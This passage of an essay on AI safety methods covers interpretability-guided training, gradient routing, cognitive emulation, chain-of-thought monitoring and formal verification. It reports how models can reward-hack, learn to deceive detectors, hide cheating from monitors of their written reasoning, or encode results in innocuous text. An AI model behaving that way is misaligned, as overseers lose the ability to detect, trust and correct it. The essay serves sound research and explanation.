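With $g=(0.3,\,0.4)$ and $d=(0,\,1)$, this leaves $(0.3,\,0)$, which doesn't push the network towards pirate speech along $d$. But the word "matey" is still in the data, and predicting it better still lowers the loss. The training program calculates updates backwards from the output, so a deletion halfway through the network affects only the earlier layers. The later layers can still learn pirate speech, and the earlier ones can learn it along another direction. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight affects the loss.

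Inoculation prompting reduces the pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the builders begin the training text with an instruction to talk like a pirate. The network would give "matey" a higher probability from the start, so the word would add less to the loss and training would change the network less. When the builders later leave out the instruction, the network should speak normally. McGrath and Balsam discussed the technique as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. McGrath points out that the technique is still open-loop, because the instruction stays the same whatever each example teaches.

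Goodfire says algorithms exist for accepting the arithmetic and rejecting the pirate speech, but the essay doesn't describe one. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was holding back some of its work, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case it proved dangerous. He also concedes that builders could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as rewriting the data. The experiment that Goodfire has published in detail uses interpretability more simply, to supply a reward during training.

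### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and judged whether each was supported. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those judgements.

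The method has four steps:

1. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks the model in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it, and the model writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the response has dealt with the mistake.
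4. The program multiplies this probability by scores for legibility and relevance. The result is the reward for reinforcement learning, which updates the model but not the copy.

A response with scores of 0.9 for legibility, 1 for relevance and 0.8 from the probe would earn a reward of 0.72. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimates that using Gemini for every judgement would have cost about $344,000.

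Goodfire said in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced that it had raised $150 million, that it had used reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations "by half". The paper reports a 58% reduction, most of which depended on running the probes while the model answered questions. The trained model on its own produced 10% fewer hallucinations. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answers contributed another 35 percentage points, apparently because the model became more careful in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points came from the mistakes that the retractions and corrections resolved. Reaching the full 58% also required generating 32 responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to choose one. Without any reinforcement learning, the original model produced about 30% fewer hallucinations when it used the same monitoring probes and inserted its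 own corrections.

The training did little visible damage. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer before and after, so it hadn't become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed about the same, although its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer break down into nonsense.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. The probes that had supplied the reward selected equally good responses whether they ran on the activations of the trained model or the frozen copy, though this comparison used only one training run. When the monitoring probes flagged a claim in the trained model's answers, they were right 85% of the time, but they detected only 56% of the false claims. Gemini judged both the training data and the final results, so any systematic error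 could have affected both. The team audited a sample by hand to reduce this risk.

Without the frozen copy, training could change the probe's score without changing what the model writes. Suppose the probe gives a false claim a score of 3, where anything below zero counts as true. If the training program could work backwards through the probe, it could shift the model's activations until the score was −1 while the model still made the same false claim. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the model being trained can change the score only by writing something different. It could still learn to write false text that the probe scores as true, but in this experiment it was apparently easier to learn to handle mistakes properly. McGrath said that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to get false claims past the probe.

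### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing gives builders a different kind of choice: which part of a network learns from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed backpropagation by attaching a weight $\alpha$ to each connection between units. If a unit $v$ feeds into units $u$, the signal that $v$ receives from a training example is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

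The marked derivatives are the altered ones. When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Suppose $v$ would normally receive signals of 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of 0.8. If the builders set the second $\alpha$ to 0 for this example, $v$ receives only 0.3. This changes how the network learns from the example without changing how it calculates its answer.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer language model on web text. Whenever the model had to predict the word "California", they let only one residual channel in most of its layers receive the learning signal. After training, that channel was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they hadn't restricted the learning signal for those words. They call this absorption, and suggest that once a region has features for some examples, the network uses them for related examples too, so it is less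 likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

Absorption could help builders remove dangerous knowledge that they can't label completely. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a small set of neurons, then deleted the neurons. This also damaged the model's general ability, so they repaired it with a little training on ordinary text. They then gave the model two virology texts to test how easily it would relearn the subject. Its loss remained 0.182 higher than before on virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, which suggests that the deletion removed some of its knowledge of virology, but far from all of it.

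They also trained an agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid, where the supervisor could see only some of the squares it reached. The agent could tell which squares the supervisor could see. With ordinary rewards, it avoided ghosts on those squares and sought them out on the others. Gradient routing put the two behaviours in separate modules, so the researchers could use only the diamond-seeking module. When the supervisor could see 5% of the squares, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods with six times as much supervision.

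A later variant, Selective Gradient Masking, blocks changes to chosen weights directly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same amount of biology removed, the model kept more of its other knowledge than one trained without the biology articles. The researchers also tracked which weights changed during training, and found that unlabelled examples of the material they wanted to remove still mostly updated the weights set aside for it, which supports the idea of absorption. Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing was sensitive to the choice of data and region, and that it made general performance worse in their language models.

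### Can builders train with a tool and still trust it?

The main objection to intentional design is that it could ruin the tools people need to check a model. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds deception, the model may become less deceptive, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised models whose written reasoning revealed plans to exploit the scoring. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution recalled that the cheating declined at first, then came back without any sign of it in the reasoning.

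Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts this argument for straightforward training of language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he describes a design that avoids the most obvious problem by keeping beliefs and desires separate, as he thinks the human brain does. A detector would read the beliefs, and the resulting reward would change only the desires, so training wouldn't directly distort what the detector reads. Byrnes adds that such a system could still happen upon a form of deception that the detector misses, get rewarded for it and repeat it. Goodfire's frozen copy has the same weakness, since a false correction gets a high reward if the probe happens to score it well.

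A commenter on *goodfire and training on interpretability* argued that selecting parts of an update would avoid the problem only if builders could correctly interpret every part, because the training pressure would otherwise shift to the parts they don't understand. This is a serious difficulty in the pirate example, where the unwanted words are in the data and the loss keeps pushing the network to produce them. It is less serious when training also rewards an acceptable alternative. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that evading the tool then only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour. In the hallucination experiment, the model could earn rewards without evading the probe, by handling its mistakes honestly.

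Goodfire responds to the wider objection by proposing to train with one set of tools and test with another. Faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, and slower ones, including AI agents that investigate a model for a long time, would check the result. McGrath admits that the tools can't be fully independent, because the most successful ones share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. If training pushed a model away from that kind of representation, several tools could fail together.

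Nanda thinks builders should worry more about a probe they keep retraining during the run than about a fixed one. A fixed probe puts pressure on one way of reading a concept, and builders may be able to train a new probe afterwards. If they retrain the probe every 100 steps, the model is under pressure to become unreadable to any such probe. He is also unsure how much useful monitoring builders would lose, since he knows of no lie detector based on a model's internals that he trusts. One critic replied that training on the internals may leave builders with nothing further to check, whereas those who train only on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and internals.

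*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives some evidence on whether a probe goes out of date when nobody trains against it. The researchers fitted a probe to tell problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then left it unchanged while reinforcement learning altered the model. In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, the probe still ranked a derivable problem above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so that underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, although a positive score was supposed to mean "derivable". An auditor who kept the original cutoff would have misclassified many of them as derivable, even though the model still contained the information needed to tell the two kinds apart.

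None of these experiments tests Goodfire's proposal to train with one tool and check with a different one. McGrath suggests auditing games, which would test whether people can still find a model's problems after this sort of training. He says companies shouldn't use intentional design on their most advanced models until researchers have run serious auditing games. Balsam wouldn't currently use it to make a model less deceptive.

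### Control without an explanation

Goodfire measures its progress by whether its tools can make training produce the desired result. A model could do well by this measure and remain as hard to understand as before. Gemma was still a dense network after the hallucination training. Prasad and colleagues could describe what the reward encouraged, but they say that the mechanisms behind the model's improvement remain "elusive".

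If builders could choose among the parts of every update, they would also have a record of what they had accepted and rejected. That would give them a more detailed version of what Lillicrap and Kording call understanding the recipe. They could look up when a network learned to talk like a pirate and from which texts. But they would have to trust the feature labels, and the record wouldn't show how the accepted parts combined in the finished network.

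Gradient routing shows builders where in a network to find one ability, and they can test this by deleting that region and measuring what the model loses. They still don't know how the region works. Cloud and colleagues think localizing abilities may be enough for safety, because builders who could control a few critical properties, such as a capacity for deception, might not need to understand the rest.

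## Cognitive emulation: machines that reason in steps people recognise

Gradient routing lets builders limit what a network can do without knowing how it does it. Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, wanted builders to set limits by understanding how the system works. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems whose capabilities builders could predict and bound. The company thought this far simpler than building an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Builders would combine simpler parts that follow the steps a person would take, instead of training one large network to go from input to final output.

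### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Deep Blue wouldn't qualify, even though people built it by hand, because its strength came from searching far more positions than any person could. An emulation would identify a threat, generate a few replies and compare them, and its builders could follow its reasoning in terms that chess players already use.

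A cognitive emulation would copy the logic of a person's reasoning without having to copy the brain's physical processes. Other researchers have hoped to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Conjecture points out that such a copy would still be a black box, though people might trust it because they trusted the person. Each part of a cognitive emulation can be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its outputs match what a person would logically conclude and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

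Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic". The term covers most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. The company accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted builders to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It cited the programming language Rust as an example of such tracking. Rust prevents a class of memory errors by default, and programmers who need to bypass the protection must mark that code "unsafe", so anyone who later finds a memory error knows where to look first.

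Builders would use what they understood to keep the system's abilities within a human range. Conjecture argued that the makers of ordinary language models can't do this, because they can't predict which abilities will appear from the known trends in how models improve with size. Users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Laws and regulations are designed for participants with roughly human abilities, so they should work better for machines that stay in that range. Conjecture therefore proposed, as a test, that an emulation should be able to replace a person in any arrangement that involves people without drastically changing what happens.

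Conjecture also expected emulations to take on new tasks as readily as people do. Its examples of human flexibility were employees, who do many kinds of work for pay, and speedrunners, who put enormous effort into finishing a video game a little faster. It thought builders could keep this flexibility and leave out most human emotions, values and desires. The examples are poor evidence for that, since employees change tasks because they want the pay and speedrunners practise because they want the record.

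Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm with an emulation. It hoped that careful users would apply emulations to the harder problem of aligning machines far more capable than people.

### Checking a contract in two ways

Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023 because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. To see what the approach might look like, suppose a company won't sign a contract unless the supplier accepts liability for at least twelve months' fees. The fees are £10,000 a month and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £100,000. Twelve months' fees come to £120,000, so the cap is £20,000 too low and the company shouldn't sign.

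An end-to-end model would take the whole contract as input and output "sign" or "don't sign". Suppose its builders train it on past contracts and its answers match those of the company's lawyers on 95% of new ones. They can expect about the same rate on similar contracts, but they can't tell from the weights which ones it will get wrong. It may have learned that contracts from one careful law firm are nearly always acceptable. If the firm became careless, the model would keep approving its contracts. The builders would have to suspect this problem before they could test for it by changing the firm's name on some contracts.

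A chain of inspectable steps could do the same job:

1. Ordinary code splits the contract into numbered clauses.
2. A language model labels each clause by subject, such as fees or liability.
3. A language model reads the fees clause and the liability clause. It copies out the monthly fee and the cap, together with the words it took them from, and code confirms that those words occur in the contract.
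4. Code multiplies the fee by twelve and compares the result with the cap.
5. A lawyer sees the verdict, the two numbers and the quoted words, and can correct any of them.

The builders would mark the labelling and the copying as Magic. They know the comparison can't depend on the law firm's name, because its only inputs are two numbers. The name might still affect how the language model reads a clause, but the lawyer can check the number against the quoted words.

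The builders can also foresee a mistake before they run the chain. If an annex halves the cap when the customer pays late, the chain will miss the change, because the copying step reads only two clauses. The builders could add a step that searches for other passages about liability. The end-to-end model also reads the annex, so it might catch the change without anyone having planned for it.

Builders can test each step separately, which helps them find faults but doesn't make the chain reliable. If step $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability

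$$\prod_i p_i$$

If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, two steps will both be right 96% of the time, and twenty steps will all be right 67% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, since a badly drafted clause could confuse both the labelling and the copying.

Neither the chain nor an end-to-end model whose only outputs are "sign" and "don't sign" can send an email or alter the contract, because their outputs are limited. This has little to do with whether anyone can read their reasoning. A general language model in the copying step would have far more abilities than the step needs. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) recommends using the most specific model that can do each task. Here, a small model trained only to copy out sums of money would be a better choice than a chatbot.

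### People as a standard of safety

One commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* objected that to make machines safe for the same reasons people are sometimes safe, builders would need to know those reasons. Another doubted that society knows how to build safe institutions, since even organisations devoted to AI safety were racing to build more capable models. A third replied that food companies routinely poisoned their customers in Victorian times but no longer do, and that medicine now does more good than harm.

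Conjecture argued that humanity has long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well and how badly it can fail. It never claimed that people are inherently safe. The argument is reasonable when applied to a machine that closely resembles a person. But people behave tolerably partly because they feel shame, want to be liked and fear prison. An emulation without most human emotions and desires would lack some of those motives, so experience with people would be a poorer guide to its behaviour.

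The speed and number of emulations cause another difficulty. A commenter pointed out that anyone who wants one human-level mind at human speed can hire a person. Emulations become more useful than employees when they are numerous or fast, but then they no longer resemble anything people have experience with. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do about 2,700 years of one person's work in a day. Builders could also limit the speed and number of copies, but this would reduce how much the emulations could accelerate alignment research.

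The range of human ability also has no clear upper limit. Another commenter noted that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. An emulation could likewise acquire a better notation or method without changing its underlying parts. In favour of the approach, a commenter with a background in neuroscience argued that builders would have far more control over an emulation than over a person. They could edit its weights, erase its memory, restore an earlier state and run it through the same test thousands of times.

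### Understood parts in combination

Builders who understand every part of a system may still not understand the whole. One commenter argued that having many components doesn't guarantee that a system is interpretable or robust, and that builders must demonstrate both properties for each design.

The contract checker can show how a combination goes wrong. Suppose the company adds a language model that redrafts rejected contracts and resubmits them until the checker approves. Tests show that the checker wrongly approves only 1 in 200 bad drafts. If the redrafting model never raises the cap and the checker's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 bad drafts gets through is

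$$1-0.995^{300}\approx 0.78$$

Both parts perform as they did in testing, but together they search for wording that the checker wrongly accepts. A builder who looked at the connection between them could foresee this and allow only three drafts, which would reduce the probability of a wrong acceptance to about 1.5%.

Conjecture planned to avoid autonomous agents and keep a person involved, so a lawyer would probably see the drafts. That helps with an obvious loop like this one, but in a larger system the builders have many more connections to examine. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred parts can form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more. Formal proofs about components can rule out some bad combinations, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely.

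Software can be hard to understand even when people wrote every line of it. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database program, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affect each other in undocumented ways. After changing a single line, programmers spend days running millions of tests, then adjust settings until the failures disappear. Leahy and Alfour use the story to argue that AI development is even worse, because a neural network has no code to read. But the story also suggests that readable parts aren't enough to make a system people understand, since every line of the database was once clear to somebody.

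Proponents of cognitive emulation want to keep systems simple. They argue that programmers normally have to understand a program to keep extending it, because otherwise it becomes too brittle to change. AI companies do not face this limit, since they can make a model more capable with more data and computing power without understanding it any better. Cognitive emulation would restore the limit by requiring builders to stop adding parts when they could no longer explain the whole system.

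### Intuition and competition

An amateur chess player rated about 1,400 raised what may be the hardest problem for Conjecture. He wrote that he consciously looks only a few moves ahead and finds most good moves through an "entirely opaque intuition", which he trained by solving puzzles and playing games. He can sometimes justify a move afterwards but can't pass the intuition on in words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess using a neural network and search, seemed to him to play the same way.

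If he is right, a machine that plays chess for human reasons would contain a large opaque network, and Conjecture couldn't make it both human-like and nearly free of Magic. The company had a partial reply, because it already counted human intuition as Magic. Builders could use a network to suggest moves and readable code to compare them. They would then know where the Magic was, but most of the machine's skill might still come from the network.

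How much this matters depends on the task. Comparing a liability cap with a year's fees is easy to break into steps, but it is harder to break down the decision whether to accept a vague promise of "reasonable efforts" from a particular supplier. An experienced lawyer may reach a view on that before having any reasons for it. Requiring the lawyer to reason through a list of steps could leave out whatever makes the lawyer good at the job.

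Commenters also expected the method to lose to its rivals. One noted that AI researchers had tried similar designs before deep learning, with little success until they switched to Magic. Conjecture itself described its path to AGI as slower, and compared the difference to that between Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Deep Blue took much more specialised human work and was far weaker.

The neuroscience commenter guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The commenter also guessed that finishing in two or three years might take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars or more. These guesses assume detailed work on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture didn't plan to copy.

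Another commenter replied that a project that starts late can still catch up. A rival project to sequence the human genome began nearly seven years after the public one, used a different technique and finished at about the same time. Someone else suggested that governments could ban AI that does things no company could pay an employee to do. Emulations then wouldn't have to outperform unrestricted models, though regulators would still need a way to measure the range of human abilities.

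Conjecture also made a commercial argument. When a language model gives a wrong answer, users may not notice, and if they do, they can only ask again. If the system works in readable steps, they can find the step that failed and edit it. A bank might accept a slower system for that reason, but a company that wants the most capable model for research probably wouldn't.

### From cognitive emulation to cognitive software

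The July 2023 introduction made the plan somewhat more concrete. Conjecture would build libraries of "macros", each automating a human-level task, and a larger system that could construct new macros with a person's help. The company wouldn't rely on ever-larger models or let a single training process determine the whole path from input to action. It promised that builders would always have a clear overview of the system's capabilities, with guarantees about what it would do and why. A system that uses language models for some steps can't fully meet that promise, because nobody can guarantee what those steps will produce. Neither the original proposal nor the introduction reports an experiment.

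By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour were calling the work "cognitive software", meaning anything one could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well, but which ordinary code can't yet do. They wanted engineers to develop, test and maintain these instructions like any other program. In their view, the evaluations that AI companies run are not proper tests, because nobody can test each part of a neural network in isolation. They also argued that if a programmer wrote a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less visible, a court could find the line and the people who approved it, whereas a company can blame "the algorithm" when a neural network has the same effect.

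Conjecture also built Tactics, a tool for writing programs around language models. One reader of the roadmap understood a tactic as a small, fairly well-tested way of combining calls to a language model, which programmers could rely on much like a feature of a programming language. The reader thought the long-term hope was to combine many tactics into a fairly legible emulation of human thinking. Tutorials that Conjecture published that month showed users how to build a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. These are useful demonstrations of the tool, but they don't test whether anyone can keep a highly capable system within a human range.

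In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. The company that proposed cognitive emulation is therefore no longer pursuing it.

### Bounded services and supervised steps

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a different way to limit AI systems. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a particular task with limited time and resources, with no need for a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. A service could be much better than people at its task, and nobody would have to understand how it worked. Drexler could accept the end-to-end contract checker as long as it only checked contracts, while Conjecture would want to see the steps in its reasoning. Both approaches have to account for combinations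 of systems, because narrow services can together do things that none can do alone.

Ought, a nonprofit research group that Conjecture credited with similar ideas, was closer to cognitive emulation. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), its researchers Stuhlmüller and Byun recommended dividing a task into steps that people understand and judging those steps, instead of training a system on whether its final results look good. Judging the steps helps most when the result is hard to judge. A company may not learn for ten years whether a contract protects it, but a lawyer can check today whether the program copied the right cap.

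OpenAI researchers tested a version of this idea on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one model to judge each step of a solution and another to judge only whether the final answer was right. They had each model choose the best of many attempted solutions to the same problems. The first chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the second for 72.4%. Mathematics suits the method unusually well, however, because people can agree on whether a step is correct. The first model also assessed only the written steps, which may differ from the computation that produced them.

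### Written reasoning as working memory

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the nearest thing in wide use to cognitive emulation, because the steps are in words that people can often follow. But nobody designed the steps. Training strengthened whatever kinds of text led to good answers, and the network that writes the text is still opaque.

There is still a reason to expect the text to matter. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers have to write down some of their work on hard enough tasks. For each token, information passes through the layers once, from first to last. A layer can use what lower layers computed for that token and earlier ones, but nothing passes back down. The only way to return a result to the first layer is to write a token, which the model then reads as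 input. In a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest calculation in which each step depends on the one before has about

$$L\,(T+1)$$

layers to work with, compared with $L$ if it writes nothing.

Suppose a three-layer model can follow one cross-reference per layer, and clause 4 of a contract leads to the relevant clause through eight references. The model can follow three, write down the clause it has reached, follow three more, write that clause down, and then follow the last two. Without these notes, it could not get past the third reference. Real layers can do more, and some problems have shortcuts that need fewer steps in a row, so nobody can say exactly when a model has to write down its intermediate steps.

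Even when the model has to write something, people may not be able to understand it. The model could use a word as a private code, or encode a result in an ordinary-looking sentence that doesn't mention it. Engineers can also design a model that feeds its activations straight back to the first layer, so that it doesn't need to write text. Such a model might reason more efficiently, but its builders would lose the most readable part of its calculation.

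In the contract checker, changing the copied cap from £100,000 to £130,000 must change the verdict, because the next step uses that number. Researchers can edit a language model's written reasoning in the same way and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without using the edited step.

### How faithful is the reasoning?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's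 R1's did so 39% of the time.

The models could use these hints without long calculation, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. It does show that readers can't assume a reason played no part just because the model didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues also trained a model further on difficult problems, rewarding only correct answers. The faithfulness of its reasoning rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

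Training can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its computation more directly if it rewards how the reasoning looks. Suppose a model can approve a contract after writing either "this clause breaks the rule, but the user wants a yes" or something bland. A grader who sees only the answer gives both attempts a score of 1. A grader who also reads the reasoning might give the frank version 0.2. Training would then make the bland version more common, but the model might still approve the contract for the same bad reason. OpenAI found something similar when it penalised models for writing down plans to cheat.

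Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning removes this direct pressure, but training still affects the text. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $R(y)$ the grade, a standard form of reinforcement learning changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log p_\theta(z\mid x)+\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\big]$$

The grade depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms, including the first, which covers the reasoning. Training therefore strengthens any reasoning that tends to come before a well-graded answer, whether or not people can follow it. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid certain statements in its answers may begin to leave them out of its reasoning too.

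Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail because the model may misbehave without writing anything that reveals it. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's statements that month also discussed keeping graders from seeing the reasoning. That precaution gives a model less reason to disguise what it writes, but it can't make the model write down a calculation it can finish in a single pass.

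## The seL4 kernel and the proposal for AI with proofs of safety

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated specification. It can cover every input the program will ever receive, whereas people who monitor a model's written reasoning check one answer at a time. One of the largest examples is seL4, a microkernel, which is a pared-down version of the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. seL4 keeps programs out of each other's memory, decides which one runs next and passes messages between them. A fault in the kernel can undermine everything that runs on top of it, so its builders designed it together with a proof that its code meets its specification.

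### One kernel at three levels of detail

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run, or stay idle. The executable specification defines how the kernel does this, which is to search its queues from the highest priority down. The C code does the same and includes all the details of memory layout.

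The proof establishes that each version does only what the version above it allows. Let $s$ be a state of the more detailed version, $\sigma$ a state of the more abstract one, and $R(\sigma,s)$ the statement that the two match. The team had to prove, for every possible step, that

$$R(\sigma,s)\ \text{and}\ s\to s'\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma\to\sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma',s')$$

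Suppose programs A and B are both ready and the code switches to A. The abstract specification allows either choice, so it has a matching step. If the code could switch to a program that was still waiting for a message, the specification would have no matching step and the proof would fail. If the code and the specification start in matching states, and every step the code can take has a matching step in the specification, the two will match for as long as they run.

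So if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or write past the end of a buffer. Klein and colleagues say they can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every situation. They need the executable specification for that, because the abstract one doesn't specify whether A or B runs first.

### Keeping the kernel provable

Most of the work went into invariants, which are conditions that every operation must preserve. The team proved more than 150, including one that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. A new feature has to preserve the existing invariants, and if it introduces new ones, the rest of the kernel has to preserve those too. This gave the designers a strong reason to leave features out.

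seL4's designers moved nearly all device drivers out of the kernel, along with decisions about how much memory each program gets. They kept interrupts (signals that a device needs attention) switched off most of the time and had the kernel check for them at a few points. Otherwise the proof would have had to account for interruptions halfway through almost any change to the kernel's data. They also gave up some ordinary features of C, such as `goto` and calls through function pointers. The proof covered the kernel running on only one processor.

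These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with a hand-tuned routine, although the team hadn't yet added the 224-cycle version to the verified code.

The main drawback was the labour required. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, the language closest to the processor's own instructions. The proof had 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts that at about 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years in total.

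Changes could also take a lot of work. The team designed and wrote one new operation in a day and updated the proof in under a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that much of the proof depended on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Student projects and work on a version for other processors found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144, mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and places where someone had forgotten to update the code.

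### What the proof leaves out

Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, the code now has the same bugs as the specification. But they reply that the specification is much easier to reason about and is a third the size of the code when both are written in the same notation. Someone still has to decide whether the specification describes the kernel people want.

The proof also depends on assumptions about everything beneath the code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and the code that starts the kernel are correct, and that the hardware works as its makers describe. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or work correctly. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so a program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes. The original proof also assumed that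 the compiler was correct, but for some processors the team has since proved that the machine code matches the C code.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for the British research programme she directs, cites a project by the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by outside expert teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

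### A water tank with a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with guarantees comparable to seL4's. Testing can find failures but can't show that there are none left. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. By their definition, a "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A controller that keeps a water tank filled can illustrate what each part does, using invented numbers.

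The world model describes what the controller's actions will lead to. Every minute, the controller pumps in $u$ centimetres of water, from 0 to 5, and people draw off $d$ centimetres. The level $h$ changes to

$$h' = h+u-d,\qquad 0\le d\le 3$$

The model doesn't predict how much people will use, or even how likely each amount is. It only sets limits.

The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the level must always stay between 10 and 90 centimetres.

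The verifier has to establish that the controller meets the specification whatever people do within those limits. Near the top, the worst case is that nobody uses any water. Near the bottom, it is that people use 3 centimetres. An action is therefore safe if

$$13-h\ \le\ u\ \le\ 90-h$$

At 88 centimetres, the controller may add at most 2, and at 11 it must add at least 2. The pump can satisfy this rule at every level from 10 to 90, so a controller that always obeys it will keep the tank within its limits at the end of every minute.

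Builders can either prove in advance that the controller will always obey the rule, or check each action before the pump carries it out. If the level is 88 and the controller proposes adding 4, the check rejects this and a simple backup takes over. The backup adds 3 centimetres if the level is below the halfway mark and nothing if it is above. Similarly, a few lines of code could make any chess engine return a legal move.

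A proof this complete isn't possible for many real systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability that a system will break its specification. They grade each of the three parts by how much assurance it would give. World models, for example, range from opaque learned simulators to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics.

### Computing a bound for a neural network

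Suppose the controller is a neural network and its builders want a proof in advance. They start with levels from 84 to 88 centimetres, where adding up to 2 is always safe. Let $x$ be 0 at 84 centimetres and 1 at 88. The network has two hidden neurons:

$$a=\max(0,\,2x+1),\qquad b=\max(0,\,3x),\qquad u=a-b$$

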